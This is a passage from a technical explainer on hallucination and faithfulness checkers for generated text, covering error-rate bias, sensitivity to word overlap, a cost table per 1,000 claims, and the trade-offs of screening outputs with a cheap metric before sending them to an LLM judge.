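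Balanced accuracy also does not show which kind of mistake a checker makes. On ExpertQA, which has answers to questions written by specialists, GPT-4-turbo accepted 68% of the supported claims and rejected 53% of the unsupported ones. MiniCheck's two rates were nearly the reverse, and its balanced accuracy was the same. On summaries of media interviews, GPT-4-turbo underestimated the error rate of the best system by 12 percentage points, while a smaller MiniCheck model overestimated it by 11.

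All five checkers also showed some of the same bias as word-overlap metrics. Godbole and Jia grouped claims by the share of their 2-grams that occur in the source. The checkers caught only about half of the unsupported claims in summaries and long answers when overlap was highest, and wrongly rejected many supported claims when it was lowest. GPT-5.2's score on the CNN/DailyMail summaries suggests that newer judges have partly overcome the problem with copied text. Godbole and Jia recommend checking any metric against human labels from the intended domain. They found that using such a sample to choose the threshold consistently brought estimated error rates closer to the true ones.

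### Cost, and screening with a cheap score

Counting shared n-grams takes almost no compute. Sentence embeddings need one pass of a small model per sentence, and a system can store the source's embeddings for later use. SummaC has to process every pair of source and summary sentences, so a 40-sentence article and a 3-sentence summary take 120 passes, compared with 43 for an encoder. Question-answering metrics run several models for each question.

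The table converts published totals into dollars per 1,000 claims. The figures for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and FaithLens come from Si and colleagues, and the rest from *MiniCheck*. The two studies used different samples and prices, so only large differences in cost are meaningful.

| Checker | Cost per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|
| MiniCheck, 770 million parameters | $0.02 |
| SummaC | $0.07 |
| FaithLens | $0.08 |
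| QAFactEval | $0.14 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | $1.00 |
| GPT-4 (2024) | $8.20 |
| GPT-5.2 | $12.75 |

An obvious way to save money is to score every output with a cheap metric and send only the suspicious ones to a judge. If the cheap score costs c₁, the judge costs c₂, and a share q of the outputs goes to the judge, the average cost is

c₁ + q · c₂

The judge checks only the outputs that the first stage flags, so the pair can't catch a hallucination that the first stage misses. If the first stage used similarity to the source, it would wrongly pass output C, and the judge would never check it.

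How much work screening saves the judge depends on the task. Screening the German-English translations with LaBSE at 90% recall would cut the judge's input by about two-thirds. On RAGTruth, Sinha's embedding-based detector would send the judge nearly nine in ten good answers, so screening would save almost no work.

There is little direct evidence for such a pairing. Chen and colleagues used ROUGE to choose questions for human annotators, keeping those where a commercial model's answer scored below 0.1 against the gold answer. They did this to raise the share of hallucinations in the sample, but the method needs a gold answer and may miss subtle errors that keep most of the right words. Cherif reports that an algorithm that picks a cheaper or more expensive detector for each input cut costs by a factor of about 1.7 with little loss of quality. That test covered only 600 outputs from small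 models and did not use similarity as a first stage.

A small trained checker is a more promising first stage than a similarity score because its verdict can change when a verb is reversed. FaithLens matched GPT-5.2's average at less than a hundredth of the cost, so a second stage may not be worth paying for on text like that in LLM-AggreFact.
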